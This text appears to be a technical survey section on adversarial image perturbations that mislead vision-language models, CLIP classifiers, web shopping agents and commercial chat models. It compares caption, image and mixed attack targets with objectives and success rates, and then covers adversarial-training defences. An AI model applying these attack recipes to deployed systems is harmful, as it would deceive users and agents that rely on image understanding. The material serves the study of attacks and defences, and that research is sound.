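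The measured benefit of extra photographs is modest. With averaging over crops already removed, removing the photographs too lowered the result by another 12 percentage points on GPT-6 Luna and 8 on GPT-6 Astra. Both drops are smaller than the 18-point discrepancy on GPT-6 Luna. Varying the number of extra photographs from one to five made little difference on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

The same study ran *SGHA-Attack* on six commercial models and found success rates of at most 4%. The original generated pictures were unavailable, so the researchers used the single target photograph instead, which means this was not a fair test of using several generated pictures.

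## When caption targets work

Most of the victim models discussed so far generate their answers from patch tokens, which a caption target affects only indirectly. Other systems compare an image's global embedding with text embeddings, and a caption target acts on the similarity that determines their result. Caption targets can also work on chat models and ordinary classifiers, but the most successful attacks contrast the wanted caption with an unwanted one instead of only pulling the image toward a single caption.

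### Systems that compare images with text

A zero-shot classifier sorts pictures into categories without any training on those particular categories. A CLIP-based classifier turns each label into a sentence, such as "a photo of a dog", and embeds it. It then chooses the label k for which

f(x′) · g(cₖ)

is largest. A caption-target attack raises this number for one label. If the surrogate and the victim share their encoders, the attack optimises the victim's own score. Cross-modal search uses the same comparison to find the pictures or recordings that best match a typed query.

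The modality gap matters less here because moving an image toward the text region makes it more similar to every label, and only the ranking of the labels counts.

Zhang, Jha and colleagues tested caption targets in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) on ImageBind and AudioCLIP, both of which embed images, text and sound in one space. They paired 100 ImageNet photographs with random labels and ran 7,500 PGD steps toward each label's sentence. With full access to the model's weights and a per-pixel limit of 1, the attack made ImageBind assign the target label to 93% of the photographs and AudioCLIP to 90%. A limit of 4 raised both figures to 100%.

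At a limit of 1, the altered photographs had an average similarity of 0.57 with their target sentences on ImageBind, about twice the 0.29 of ordinary photographs with their own labels. In the four-axis model used earlier to illustrate the modality gap, an altered boat photo that scores 0.57 against the caption "dog" still scores almost 0.7 against "boat", so a classifier would keep the original label. In the real attacks, the label changed. They evidently add more of the target's content to the embedding than the model would predict, at least when measured on the surrogate.

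Changing a classifier's label is also easier than changing what a generative model produces. In another test, Zhang and colleagues queried ImageBind repeatedly without using its weights and stopped once the label changed. The label changed for 98% of the photographs, with an average similarity to the target of only 0.26. But when BindDiffusion generated pictures from the altered photographs' embeddings, almost none showed the target. More queries raised the similarity to 0.37, and 38% of the generated pictures then matched the target. A high success rate on a classifier is therefore weak evidence that the same image would mislead a model that generates text or images.

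The researchers ran the transfer tests with 300 steps and a limit of 16. The table shows how often the victim models assigned the target label when their image encoder was the same type as the surrogate's and when it was a different type.

| Surrogate | Victim with the same type of encoder | Two victims with the other type |
|---|---|---|
| ImageBind | 100% (OpenCLIP vision transformer) | 0% on both |
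| OpenCLIP vision transformer | 100% (ImageBind) | 1% on AudioCLIP, 0% on the OpenCLIP ResNet-50 |
| AudioCLIP | 92% (OpenCLIP ResNet-50) | 0% on both |
| OpenCLIP ResNet-50 | 88% (AudioCLIP) | 0% on both |

Transfer was nearly perfect between related models and almost absent between unrelated ones. ImageBind's image encoder started from a CLIP vision transformer, and AudioCLIP was built from a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder. Images computed on both OpenCLIP models at once succeeded 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP. Transfer could also fail within a family. The altered images worked on the partly trained version of AudioCLIP reported in the table, but not on the fully trained one.

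Amazon's Titan, a closed commercial embedding model, was much harder to mislead. Only 3% of the images transferred to it directly. The study's 42% success rate on Titan also depended on sending it many trial images.

The study did not test image targets. An attack with a caption target should do better on the classifier's own score than one with an image target, because it optimises that score directly. Caption targets had the same advantage in the surrogate scores from the 2023 experiment. An image target might still change the label, since the target class only has to rank first.

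There is less evidence on search. Zhang and colleagues tested it only with sound and with full access to the model's weights. They altered recordings so that the model would match them with a chosen caption. When they allowed larger changes, ImageBind ranked that caption first 99% of the time. The same principle should apply to pictures, but these tests don't show how well altered pictures would transfer to an unseen search system.

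### Contrasting a wanted caption with an unwanted one

A seller who wants an AI shopping assistant to mistake a black phone for a white one can write both a false caption and a true one. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) used such pairs against web agents. The attacker could alter a single picture, such as a product photo, within a perturbation limit of 16, and that picture took up less than 5% of the screenshot the agent saw.

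The attack used four CLIP models as surrogates. It raised the image's similarity to a wanted caption c⁺, such as "a white cellphone", and lowered its similarity to an unwanted caption c⁻, such as "a black cellphone". The quantity to maximise was

Σⱼ [ cos(fⱼ(x′), gⱼ(c⁺)) − cos(fⱼ(x′), gⱼ(c⁻)) ]

where j runs over the four surrogates. With embeddings of length one, each term in the sum equals

fⱼ(x′) · ( gⱼ(c⁺) − gⱼ(c⁻) )

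The subtraction removes everything the two caption embeddings share, including most of what separates captions from pictures. In the four-axis model, the caption "dog" minus the caption "boat" is (0, 0.24, −0.24, 0). The text-only component, which accounted for most of a single caption's pull, cancels out, so the attack now gains only by adding "dog" or removing "boat".

Wu and colleagues gave a simpler reason for including the unwanted caption: it moves the image away from its original meaning. Both effects could contribute, and their experiments don't separate them.

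The attack transferred to GPT-4o. When GPT-4o captioned the altered pictures, 38% of its captions contained the false information the attacker wanted. An agent that used these captions did what the attacker wanted in 19% of tasks. When the agent had no captions and had to interpret the picture within the screenshot, the rate fell to 10%.

A simulated test helps explain the drop. The researchers placed four pictures on a blank page and asked a model to choose the first one that matched the false description. The attack succeeded 13% of the time when the altered picture was small compared with the page and text on the page described the original, and 55% of the time when the picture was larger and the text was absent.

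The appendix tests parts of the method on GPT-4V by counting how often its caption had the same meaning as the target.

| Version of the attack | Captions that matched the target |
|---|---|
| Complete, with four surrogates | 71% |
| Without the unwanted caption | 46% |
| With only one surrogate | 9% to 31%, depending on the surrogate |

The attack also worked much better when the researchers computed the changes on a version of the image only 180 pixels across. They suggested that a larger image gives the search more ways to overfit to the surrogates.

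The 46% result gives some evidence of how well a caption target can do with better optimisation, which the crop-matching attacks left open. A plain caption target, used with several surrogates and a low working resolution, changed a commercial model's answers nearly half the time. In other studies, the plain image target succeeded at most 2% of the time on GPT-4o. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the victim models and judging rules differed and short phrases such as "a blue boat" are easier targets than full sentences. Still, they suggest that caption targets have done poorly partly because of weak optimisation.

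Neither the main experiments nor the appendix includes an image target. The study therefore shows that caption targets can work on closed models, but not that they work better than image targets.

### Matching a change instead of a caption

Another way to use text is to compare differences between embeddings. To get a photograph of a boat classified as a dog, the attacker shifts the photograph's embedding in the same direction as the text embedding moves when "boat" is changed to "dog". Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, use this idea in an attack called UnivIntruder. It uses one CLIP model and a public set of pictures, which need not resemble the victim's training data, to compute a single pattern of pixel changes that the attacker can add to any photograph.

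The attack calculates one difference between images and one between captions:

D = f(x′) − f(x)

T = g(target) − g(source)

It then raises cos(D, T). To see what this does to the modality gap, suppose that every image embedding consists of a constant part m shared by all images and a part a(x) that depends on the picture. Suppose likewise that every caption embedding consists of a constant n and a part b(c) that depends on the words. An ordinary caption-target attack maximises

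f(x′) · g(c) = f(x′) · n + f(x′) · b(c)

The first term on the right rewards the image for moving toward captions in general, whatever the target caption says. With differences, the constants cancel:

D = [m + a(x′)] − [m + a(x)] = a(x′) − a(x)

T = [n + b(target)] − [n + b(source)] = b(target) − b(source)

In the four-axis model, changing the boat photo into the dog photo gives D = (0, 0.707, −0.707, 0), and changing the boat caption into the dog caption gives T = (0, 0.24, −0.24, 0). These differences point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1, even though the dog photo and its caption have a similarity of only 0.31.

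The offset cancels exactly only if it is the same for every picture and every caption, which is at best approximately true. Cosine similarity also ignores length, so a tiny change in the right direction scores as high as a complete one.

Xu and colleagues gave a different reason for the subtraction. They wanted to remove biases in the public pictures, such as a slight blue tint, that would otherwise influence the pattern. The same algebra applies in both cases, because anything that adds the same amount to f(x′) and f(x) cancels.

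UnivIntruder also compares the target label with every other label by calculating cos(D, T) for each, then raises the target's score relative to the rest. During the search, it randomly rotates, shifts, scales and flips the altered pictures and covers parts of them.

The researchers removed these components one at a time and measured how often ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which have no text encoder, gave the target label, "hen". The limit was 32, larger than in most other studies.

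| Version of the attack | ResNet | VGG | MobileNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.6% | 65.8% | 85.2% | 63.5% |
| Embeddings instead of differences | 66.8% | 45.1% | 70.7% | 48.7% |
| No competing labels | 20.4% | 16.3% | 25.0% | 13.6% |
| No random transformations | 2.4% | 0.4% | 11.5% | 6.5% |

Using differences added 11 to 21 percentage points on ImageNet. It added 5 to 11 points on CIFAR-100, which has small pictures in 100 categories, and had almost no effect on CIFAR-10, which has 10 categories.

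These figures may understate the benefit of removing the offset between images and captions. The version without differences still compared the target with competing labels, and a term that raises every label's score equally cannot change that comparison. Removing the competing labels reduced performance by 50 to 60 points, but they may also help in other ways, for example by keeping the picture from drifting toward a similar category such as "partridge". The random transformations mattered most, and an image-target attack could use them too.

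### A direct comparison with pictures

Xu and colleagues also replaced the text embeddings in UnivIntruder with image embeddings, using 1 to 16 photographs per label. Against a ResNet-50 classifier on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, text worked at least as well as 16 photographs per label. The rest of the method stayed the same, so this is unusually direct evidence that a well-designed caption target can match an image target.

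The goal of the attack may explain why text did so well. The victim had to choose a category, and the word "hen" names the category without specifying a particular bird or background. A handful of photographs also includes details unrelated to being a hen. In most of the earlier comparisons, the victim had to reproduce the content of a full sentence, and a picture of the whole scene may be more useful for that.

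UnivIntruder also worked on commercial chat models. The researchers added the "hen" pattern to 100 ImageNet photographs, with a limit of 16, and asked each model to classify them.

| Victim | Only the target named | Target and original both named | Target recognised as an artificial layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52% | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 34% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 38% | 24% |

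The published attack success rates of 80%, 64% and 54% combine the first two columns. If success requires the victim to replace the original object with the target, the rate on GPT-4o is only 16%. GPT-4o also described the hen as an unnatural transparent layer in about a quarter of its answers, which suggests that the pattern contained recognisable hen-like features.

The attack on chat models was tested only with "hen" as the target, which probably helped it succeed. Among the five labels tried on ImageNet classifiers, "hen" had the highest average success rate, at 69.7%, while "Labrador retriever" had 23.0%. The chat-model results therefore don't show how well the attack would work with harder targets.

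The same pattern misled image search services, which take a picture and return similar ones. Published success rates ranged from 53% on Google to 84% on Baidu. These rates include results for related animals and for objects that merely looked hen-like, such as a plate with a hen-like pattern. The rate for results that clearly matched the target was above 40% on all four services tested.

The researchers also tried the plain caption-target attack from *Adversarial Illusions* on four generative systems. It worked on BindDiffusion and PandaGPT but failed on GPT-4o and the image generator DALL·E 3, whereas UnivIntruder worked on all four. These are individual examples, but they fit the transfer results above, where a plain caption target worked on models closely related to the surrogate and rarely on others.

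### Changing one object and keeping the scene

Sometimes an attacker wants to change only part of what the victim reports. In *Replace-then-Perturb*, Jang, Lyu and colleagues (2024) give the example of an apple among books, alphabet blocks and pencils. The victim should mistake the apple for a baseball but still describe everything else correctly. A global caption target of "a baseball" pulls the whole image toward that phrase, so the victim may report a baseball but give odd answers about what lies beneath it. An ordinary photograph of a baseball has a similar drawback as a target, because it has its own background and lacks the books and blocks.

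*V-Attack* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by applying text to individual parts of the picture. Each layer of a vision transformer computes a "value" vector for every patch and then mixes these vectors across the picture, so the final patch tokens contain a lot of information about the whole scene. The researchers found that the last layer's value vectors, before mixing, matched the words for nearby objects better than the patch tokens did. For a picture with a dog and a horse, the highest similarity to the word "dog" was 0.28 for the value vectors and 0.22 for the patch tokens.

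To turn a dog into a cat, V-Attack first refines the value vectors by comparing them with one another. It then measures how similar each one is to the word "dog" and selects those above the midpoint between the highest and lowest similarity. For the selected patches only, it maximises

Σᵢ [ cos(vᵢ, g("cat")) − cos(vᵢ, g("dog")) ]

where vᵢ is the value vector of patch i, projected into the space shared with text. Like the attack on web agents, this subtracts one caption from another.

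The researchers tested the attack on 300 MS-COCO pictures with a limit of 16. GPT-4o scored each answer 1 if it mentioned the new object and not the old one, 0 if it mentioned only the old one, and 0.5 otherwise. The table shows average scores for one-sentence descriptions.

| Attack | LLaVA | InternVL | DeepSeek-VL | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain caption target | 0.051 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.028 |
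| Plain image target | 0.103 | 0.125 | 0.073 | 0.039 |
| M-Attack | 0.370 | 0.405 | 0.483 | 0.544 |
| V-Attack | 0.504 | 0.536 | 0.560 | 0.668 |

Plain caption targets did worst on all four victim models, so using text is not an advantage in itself, even for changing a single object. The ranking was the same when the models answered questions about the object. Some of the gap is due to V-Attack and M-Attack using several surrogate models and random crops, while the two plain attacks used neither.

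V-Attack's lead over M-Attack doesn't show that caption targets work better than image targets either, because the two attacks differ in more than the target. V-Attack also uses text to find the object. Without that step, its score on DeepSeek-VL for questions about the object fell from 0.636 to 0.463. An image-target attack could use text to select patches too. V-Attack's use of value vectors also contributed to its lead, since it did better than an otherwise identical version that used patch tokens.

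The scoring rule is also incomplete because it checks only for the old and new objects. An attack that replaced the entire scene could get a perfect score. In the published examples, GPT-4o still describes the original surroundings, for instance reporting an apple next to a black telephone on a desk, but the scores don't measure how often this happens.

Jang and colleagues solve the same problem with a picture. Their method uses a segmentation model to find the region that matches a phrase such as "apple", then erases that region and uses an image generator to fill the space with a baseball. The edited photograph becomes the target, and the attack moves the original's patch tokens toward the target's. The two pictures are the same outside the edited region, so matching the target also means keeping the books and blocks as they are.

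Replace-then-Perturb removes the main drawback of an image target for small changes, but it depends on two additional models. When the goal is to turn an apple into a baseball, the target will contain errors if the segmentation misses part of the apple or the generator draws the baseball poorly. V-Attack needs only the words for the old and new objects, though it can select the wrong patches if CLIP matches the old object's word to the image poorly. Nie and colleagues did not compare V-Attack with Replace-then-Perturb, so their experiments don't show which transfers better.

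### When a target picture is hard to find

With a caption target, the attacker does not need to find, generate or edit a picture. This matters most when the target has no obvious appearance. For example, Zhang and colleagues aligned a painting by René Magritte with his remark "Everything we see hides another thing". An image generator could illustrate that sentence, but the result would be one interpretation among many, and the attack would also try to match all of its incidental details.

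Text is also convenient when an attack needs many targets at once. UnivIntruder compares "hen" with the other 999 ImageNet labels, which can all come from a list of words. The version with image embeddings needs at least one photograph for each label.

Caption targets depend on CLIP having learned what the words look like. Xu and colleagues tested this on PubFig, a collection of photographs of 83 celebrities, where the attack had to make a classifier recognise the wrong person. A single photograph per person worked better than text, and four raised the success rate above 90%.

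## Combining picture and caption targets

An attacker who has both a target picture and a target caption can use them together, and each may supply what the other lacks. If the caption describes a sea otter with a pearl earring and the image generator leaves out the earring, the caption still supplies it. The picture supplies the fur, the pose and an embedding that lies among those of other images. Adding text has helped in some published tests, but usually by less than the overall results suggest, because the same attacks also push the image away from its original content.

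### A target between the picture and the caption

Let t be the target picture, c the target caption, x the original image and c₀ a caption that describes the original. A general mixed attack maximises

α f(x′)·f(t) + (1 − α) f(x′)·g(c) − β [ α f(x′)·f(x) + (1 − α) f(x′)·g(c₀) ]

The weight α, between 0 and 1, divides the objective between picture and caption, and β sets how strongly it pushes away from the source. With β = 0, the formula reduces to the image target alone at α = 1 and the caption target alone at α = 0.

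Every term contains f(x′) exactly once, so the whole expression equals f(x′) · v, where

v = α f(t) + (1 − α) g(c) − β [ α f(x) + (1 − α) g(c₀) ]

With a single surrogate, a mixed attack is therefore the same search as before, aimed at a point between the picture's embedding and the caption's. In the four-axis model with equal weights and no push, that point is about (0.56, 0.59, 0, 0.59). The text-only axis accounts for 34% of its squared length, compared with 90% for the caption "dog" and 0% for the dog photo.

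The two targets conflict when a change that raises one similarity lowers the other. At the start, they are mostly compatible. From the boat photo, the directions toward the dog photo and the caption are about 74 degrees apart, and both add "dog" and remove "boat". Once the embedding reaches that of the dog photo, the picture similarity is at its maximum, and the caption term pushes the embedding almost entirely along the text-only axis. Any further move toward the caption then lowers the similarity to the picture. At each pixel where the two terms call for opposite changes, PGD follows the term with the larger weighted gradient.

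Each target's influence can change during the search, even when α stays the same. The pull toward a target weakens as the image approaches it, and attacks bring images much closer to target pictures than to captions. A small text weight can therefore matter more late in the search than at the beginning.

Pushing away from the source may make text safer to use, because subtracting the source caption cancels part of the difference between captions and pictures, as subtracting an unwanted caption did in the attack on web agents. In the four-axis model with equal weights, a push of β = 0.7 reduces the text-only share of v's squared length from 34% to about 5%. A fair test of mixed targets therefore has to measure the effects of the text and the push separately.

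### How Chain of Attack uses captions

*Chain of Attack*, by Xie and colleagues, uses such a mixture. Before the search, GPT-4 shortens the target sentence to its visible content, for example by removing "to learn how to play" from a sentence about a girl taking a tennis lesson. Stable Diffusion draws the target picture, and a chat model writes a caption for the original photograph.

During the search, a captioning model called ClipCap describes the altered image again at every step. In one published run, its captions went from "A bird in the park" to "Two young boys playing baseball on a field". The attack then combines each image with its caption in a fused embedding

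F = α f(image) + (1 − α) g(caption)

and scales it to length one. There are three of these: F₀ for the original photograph and its caption, Fₜ for the target picture and target caption, and F′ for the altered image and ClipCap's latest caption. The loss, which the attack maximises despite its name, is

max( F′·Fₜ − β F′·F₀ + γ, 0 )

The constant γ affects the search only by keeping the expression above zero, because the gradient vanishes below zero. The printed formula puts the difference inside absolute-value bars, which would reward changes in the wrong direction whenever the difference was negative. The published code omits the bars.

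ClipCap's caption is ordinary text, so no gradient passes through it to the pixels, but it still affects each step through F′. While the caption describes a bird, the text part of F′ doesn't match the target caption, and the image is pulled strongly toward that target. Once the caption is close to the target caption, the text part nearly matches, and most of the remaining pull comes from the target picture. This is inferred from the formulas, not measured, but it suggests that fresh captions could keep the attack from pushing the image further into the text region than necessary.

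### Changing the weight

Xie and colleagues tested five values of α on four victim models. The table gives average text-to-text CLIP scores and includes the plain targets for comparison. The plain attacks used neither the push nor the generated captions, so their rows are not true endpoints of the α scale.

| Target | ViECap | SmallCap | UniDiffuser | LLaVA-1.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image target | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.700 | 0.449 |
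| Mixed, α = 0.9 (mostly picture) | 0.767 | 0.667 | 0.725 | 0.454 |
| Mixed, α = 0.7 | 0.790 | 0.672 | 0.740 | 0.457 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 0.806 | 0.668 | 0.749 | 0.487 |
| Mixed, α = 0.3 | 0.821 | 0.638 | 0.752 | 0.462 |
| Mixed, α = 0.1 (mostly caption) | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.712 | 0.454 |
| Plain caption target | 0.770 | 0.558 | 0.656 | 0.447 |

The best weight differs for every victim. On ViECap, where the plain caption target had a higher CLIP score than the plain image target, the attack scores highest with 90% text. On SmallCap, where the plain caption target did much worse than the plain image target, the attack scores highest with 30% text, and its score falls steeply beyond 50%. LLaVA's peak at equal weights is less convincing, because the scores on either side are much lower and one of the five scoring encoders contributes about two-fifths of the rise from α = 0.7.

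The paper's main results for these four victims match the best value in each column, which means that the researchers tuned the weight to each victim. An attacker limited to pure transfer could not do that. Tuning helped only slightly, though, since a fixed α of 0.5 would have done at most 0.017 worse on any of the four and would still have beaten both plain targets on all of them.

The next table counts only the answers that matched the target, recalculated from the published rates as before.

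| Victim | Plain image target | Chain of Attack |
|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 67.4% | 97.3% |
| SmallCap | 42.0% | 47.1% |
| UniDiffuser | 81.6% | 89.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With the mixed attack, the published success rate on the 7B version of LLaVA rose from 2.6% to 14.5%, but nearly all of the increase came from answers that matched neither the original nor the target. The model almost never gave the answer the attacker had chosen.

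### Does the gain come from the text or from the push?

Xie and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time to the plain image target to separate their effects, using UniDiffuser as the only victim model.

| Version | CLIP score | Published success rate | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain image target | 0.700 | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| With fused embeddings | 0.713 | 90.6% | 82.5% |
| With a new caption at every step | 0.738 | 91.7% | 84.7% |
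| With the push away from the source | 0.752 | 94.2% | 89.5% |

The two text steps account for 0.038 of the 0.052 gain in CLIP score, but only 3.1 of the 7.9 percentage points gained in full successes. The push accounts for the other 4.8 points. Full successes matter more, because the attacker wants the victim to describe the target. The effects of the text and the push can't be cleanly separated, though, because the attack pushes away from a fused embedding that includes the original photograph's caption.

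The size of the first text step is also uncertain because the first two rows may differ in their surrogate. The UniDiffuser scores for unaltered photographs, plain caption targets and plain image targets match those in the 2023 paper to the third decimal place with all five scoring encoders, so Xie and colleagues probably reused them. *Chain of Attack* used ViT-B/16 as its surrogate, whereas the 2023 paper's example was ViT-B/32. A different surrogate could account for some or all of the 0.013 difference.

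A separate test varied β from 0.6 to 0.9 on four victims, and no victim's CLIP score changed by more than 0.013. The push doesn't seem to need careful tuning within that range, but the test never set β to zero, and it changed γ along with β so that the two summed to 1.

The same paper has some evidence against early overfitting. With the complete attack, UniDiffuser's score rose from 0.618 after 10 steps to 0.737 after 50 and 0.752 after 100. If this mixed attack had overfitted to its surrogate early in the search, the score should have peaked sooner. Xie and colleagues ran this test only on UniDiffuser, which is easy to attack, and did not repeat it with a plain caption target.

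### Using the victim's own answers

Zhao and colleagues brought text in differently. They began with an image altered toward a target picture, then used the victim's answers to refine it. The second stage, called MF-tt for "matching text-text features", maximises

S(x′) = g( answer(x′) ) · g(c)

where answer(x′) is what the victim writes about the altered image. Both embeddings come from the text encoder, so the image does not have to move toward the text region to score well.

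The attacker can't calculate a gradient through a hidden victim and has to estimate one. The method adds N small random patterns δₙ to the image, each scaled by a small number σ, and asks the victim about every version. It then combines the patterns according to how much each one improved the answer:

estimated gradient = (1 / Nσ) Σₙ [ S(x′ + σδₙ) − S(x′) ] δₙ

A pattern counts positively if it moves the answer closer to the target caption and negatively if it moves it further away. The researchers used 100 patterns in each of 8 steps, or about 800 queries per image.

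| Victim | Image target alone | With the query stage | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Img2Prompt | 0.476 | 0.791 | 0.315 |
| LLaVA | 0.400 | 0.542 | 0.142 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 0.095 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.522 | 0.614 | 0.092 |
| BLIP | 0.755 | 0.846 | 0.091 |
| UniDiffuser | 0.700 | 0.743 | 0.043 |

The largest gains came on Img2Prompt and LLaVA, where transfer alone had almost no effect. The stage optimises the same kind of text-to-text CLIP score that the researchers used to evaluate it, so the table may overstate how often the answers described the target.

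The attack uses so many queries that it is no longer pure transfer, and a service that limits or monitors repeated queries could interfere with it. The experiment never started the query stage from an image made with a caption target, so it doesn't show whether the target picture was needed. In another test, on UniDiffuser, the researchers split a total pixel limit of 8 between the two stages, and a combination worked better than either stage alone.

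On UniDiffuser, *Chain of Attack* scored 0.752 without querying the victim, slightly above the query-based attack's 0.743. A mixed target can therefore help as much as several hundred queries when transfer attacks already work well on the victim.

### Adding text when any wrong answer will do

The clearest measurement of a text term comes from an untargeted attack. In *Grounding-Driven Attack*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write a short caption for each original picture, then altered the picture to reduce two equally weighted similarities. The text-image term compares the altered picture's global embedding with the caption, and the image-image term compares all of the altered picture's class and patch tokens with those of the original.

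The complete method adds a third term, which disrupts the patches that match each noun phrase in the caption. It also allows larger pixel changes in the regions the caption describes and smaller ones elsewhere. The limit of 8 then applies to the average change over the picture, so some pixels can exceed it.

The surrogate was CLIP ViT-L/14, and a vision-language model judged whether each victim's caption could still describe the original picture. The table shows how often the caption could not.

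| Version | LLaVA | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-image term only | 39.0% | 25.0% | 23.5% |
| With the text-image term | 44.2% | 30.0% | 28.7% |
| With the noun-phrase term | 48.8% | 31.2% | 35.4% |
| With uneven pixel limits | 55.4% | 39.0% | 41.2% |

Adding the text-image term raised success by 5.0 to 5.2 percentage points on all three victim models. If the ablation used the same 1,000 pictures as the main test, each gain is about two and a half times its standard error. Only LLaVA contains the surrogate's encoder, so the benefit didn't depend on a matching encoder.

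The ablation does not include the text-image term alone. The nearest comparison is a baseline that Zhang and colleagues ran, an earlier attack that lowers the similarity between an image's features and a text embedding. It succeeded 41.8%, 24.2% and 24.6% of the time on the same three victim models, much like the image-image term alone. The two kinds of term probably damage partly different features, since each does about equally well alone and they do better together.

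The captions could be quite rough, since the complete attack succeeded on LLaVA 55.4% of the time with GPT-4o's captions and 55.3% of the time with those of the much smaller BLIP-2.

This result may not carry over to targeted attacks. Moving a picture away from its caption can also take it out of the region of ordinary photographs, which is a problem if the attacker needs the victim model to identify a dog, but not if any wrong answer counts. The researchers left a targeted version to future work and suggested combining two steps, removing the original content and moving the picture toward a target description.

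### Target words that guide the attack but stay out of the loss

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, present an attack called VISTA and define its target as a picture, a caption or both. However, the loss contains no caption embedding. It compares the altered image only with a target picture, using global embeddings and selected patch tokens. The experiments used target pictures from MS-COCO, so the results don't show how well a mixed target works.

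VISTA does use target words earlier, when it decides where to change the image. It covers parts of the original picture with grey squares and questions a chat model about each version. One prompt asks for a neutral description, another tests whether the model recognises the target concept, and a third encourages it to do so. The attack then concentrates its pixel changes on the regions that most affect the answers. In the pure-transfer version, the open model Qwen3-VL answers these questions, so the attacker never queries the victim.

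Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy combined four signals from the answers. Only the first, the change in the neutral description, doesn't involve the target. With that signal alone, the pure-transfer version succeeded on 87% of 100 picture pairs with GPT-5, 74% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 57% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With all four, the rates were 93%, 81% and 64%. Gains of six or seven points on 100 pairs could be due to chance, and the full version also asked Qwen3-VL 121 questions per picture instead of 41. At most, this suggests that the words for a target can help an attacker choose where to alter an image.

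### When a text term has helped

In the controlled tests, adding text to a picture term improved transfer, but replacing the picture term with text did not. The evidence is strongest for untargeted attacks, where the same small gain appeared on three open models with different encoders. For targeted attacks, the evidence comes from a single victim model, UniDiffuser, which takes CLIP's global embedding as input and already gave the target description for more than 80% of images when the attack used a plain image target.

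Adding a caption target did not make attacks succeed where image targets alone had failed, as on LLaVA-1.5. Relying too heavily on the caption could weaken the attack, as on SmallCap.

None of these studies isolates the effect of a text term in a targeted attack on a closed commercial model, or adds one to the crop and patch matching that succeeds against such models. The test suggested earlier, M-Attack with a caption target, could also include an equal mixture of picture and caption targets, with and without a push. This would show whether a caption still helps once an attack makes good use of the picture.

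## Training and testing defences against both kinds of target

Developers protecting an encoder face the same choice between text and pictures as attackers. The main method is adversarial training, in which PGD alters each training picture and the encoder learns to treat the altered version like the original. The developer can train the encoder to match the altered picture to the right caption, or to keep its embedding close to the original picture's.

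### Two ways to train a robust encoder

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the text-based method, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). For a picture x whose correct label is number i, training reduces

max −log [ exp(f(x′) · g(cᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(x′) · g(cⱼ)) ]

where cⱼ is a sentence naming label j, and the maximum runs over every x′ within the pixel limit. This is the picture half of CLIP's own loss, with two changes. Label sentences replace the captions in the batch, and the worst version of the picture that PGD can find replaces the picture itself. The method improved robustness by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

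Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed the picture-based method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings). It reduces

max ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

where φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ is the one in training, both before CLIP scales their output to length one. FARE needs no labels and no text encoder.

TeCoA's loss depends only on the differences between the label sentences' scores, so an attack that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change the loss. In the four-axis model, a caption target gets most of its score from movement along the text-only axis. This movement raises all the labels' scores together, so TeCoA barely penalises it. FARE penalises movement in every direction. Neither method trains on a chosen target. PGD pushes the picture away from its correct label in TeCoA and away from its original embedding in FARE.

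Some later methods combine the two approaches. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes one such method, AdvFLYP, which keeps both the embeddings and the label predictions close to those of the original model.

### Captions and answers under attack

Schlarmann and colleagues trained both kinds of encoder on ImageNet for two epochs, with a pixel limit of 2 or 4. They then replaced the original CLIP in LLaVA-1.5 7B with each encoder, without retraining the rest of the model. The attacks had full access to LLaVA and were designed to spoil its captions and answers. The table gives CIDEr scores for MS-COCO captions and accuracy on VQAv2, a collection of questions about pictures.

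| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, unaltered | Captions, attack limit of 4 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attack limit of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 2 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, trained at 2 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, trained at 4 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

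FARE did better than TeCoA on unaltered pictures at both training limits. Under attack, FARE had a clear lead only on captions with the encoders trained at the limit of 4, and TeCoA was slightly ahead on questions. Even the best encoder lost more than half its caption score under attack, so "robust" here means only that the model still gives some useful answers.

Schlarmann and colleagues also ran targeted attacks that tried to make LLaVA output an exact string, such as "Sell your stocks" followed by a false warning of a market crash. They tested six strings on 25 pictures each, with 10,000 steps per attack. Every attack on the original CLIP succeeded at limits of 2 and 4. No attack succeeded against the encoders trained at 4, or against those trained at 2 when the limit was 2. When the limit was 4, attacks on the encoders trained at 2 succeeded in 3.3% of cases with TeCoA and 2.0% with FARE.

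Zero successes in 150 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%, and attacks that make larger changes to the image can succeed. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested attacks with three strings on the FARE encoder trained at a limit of 4. At a limit of 8, the default in many of the transfer comparisons, 12% of the attacks succeeded.

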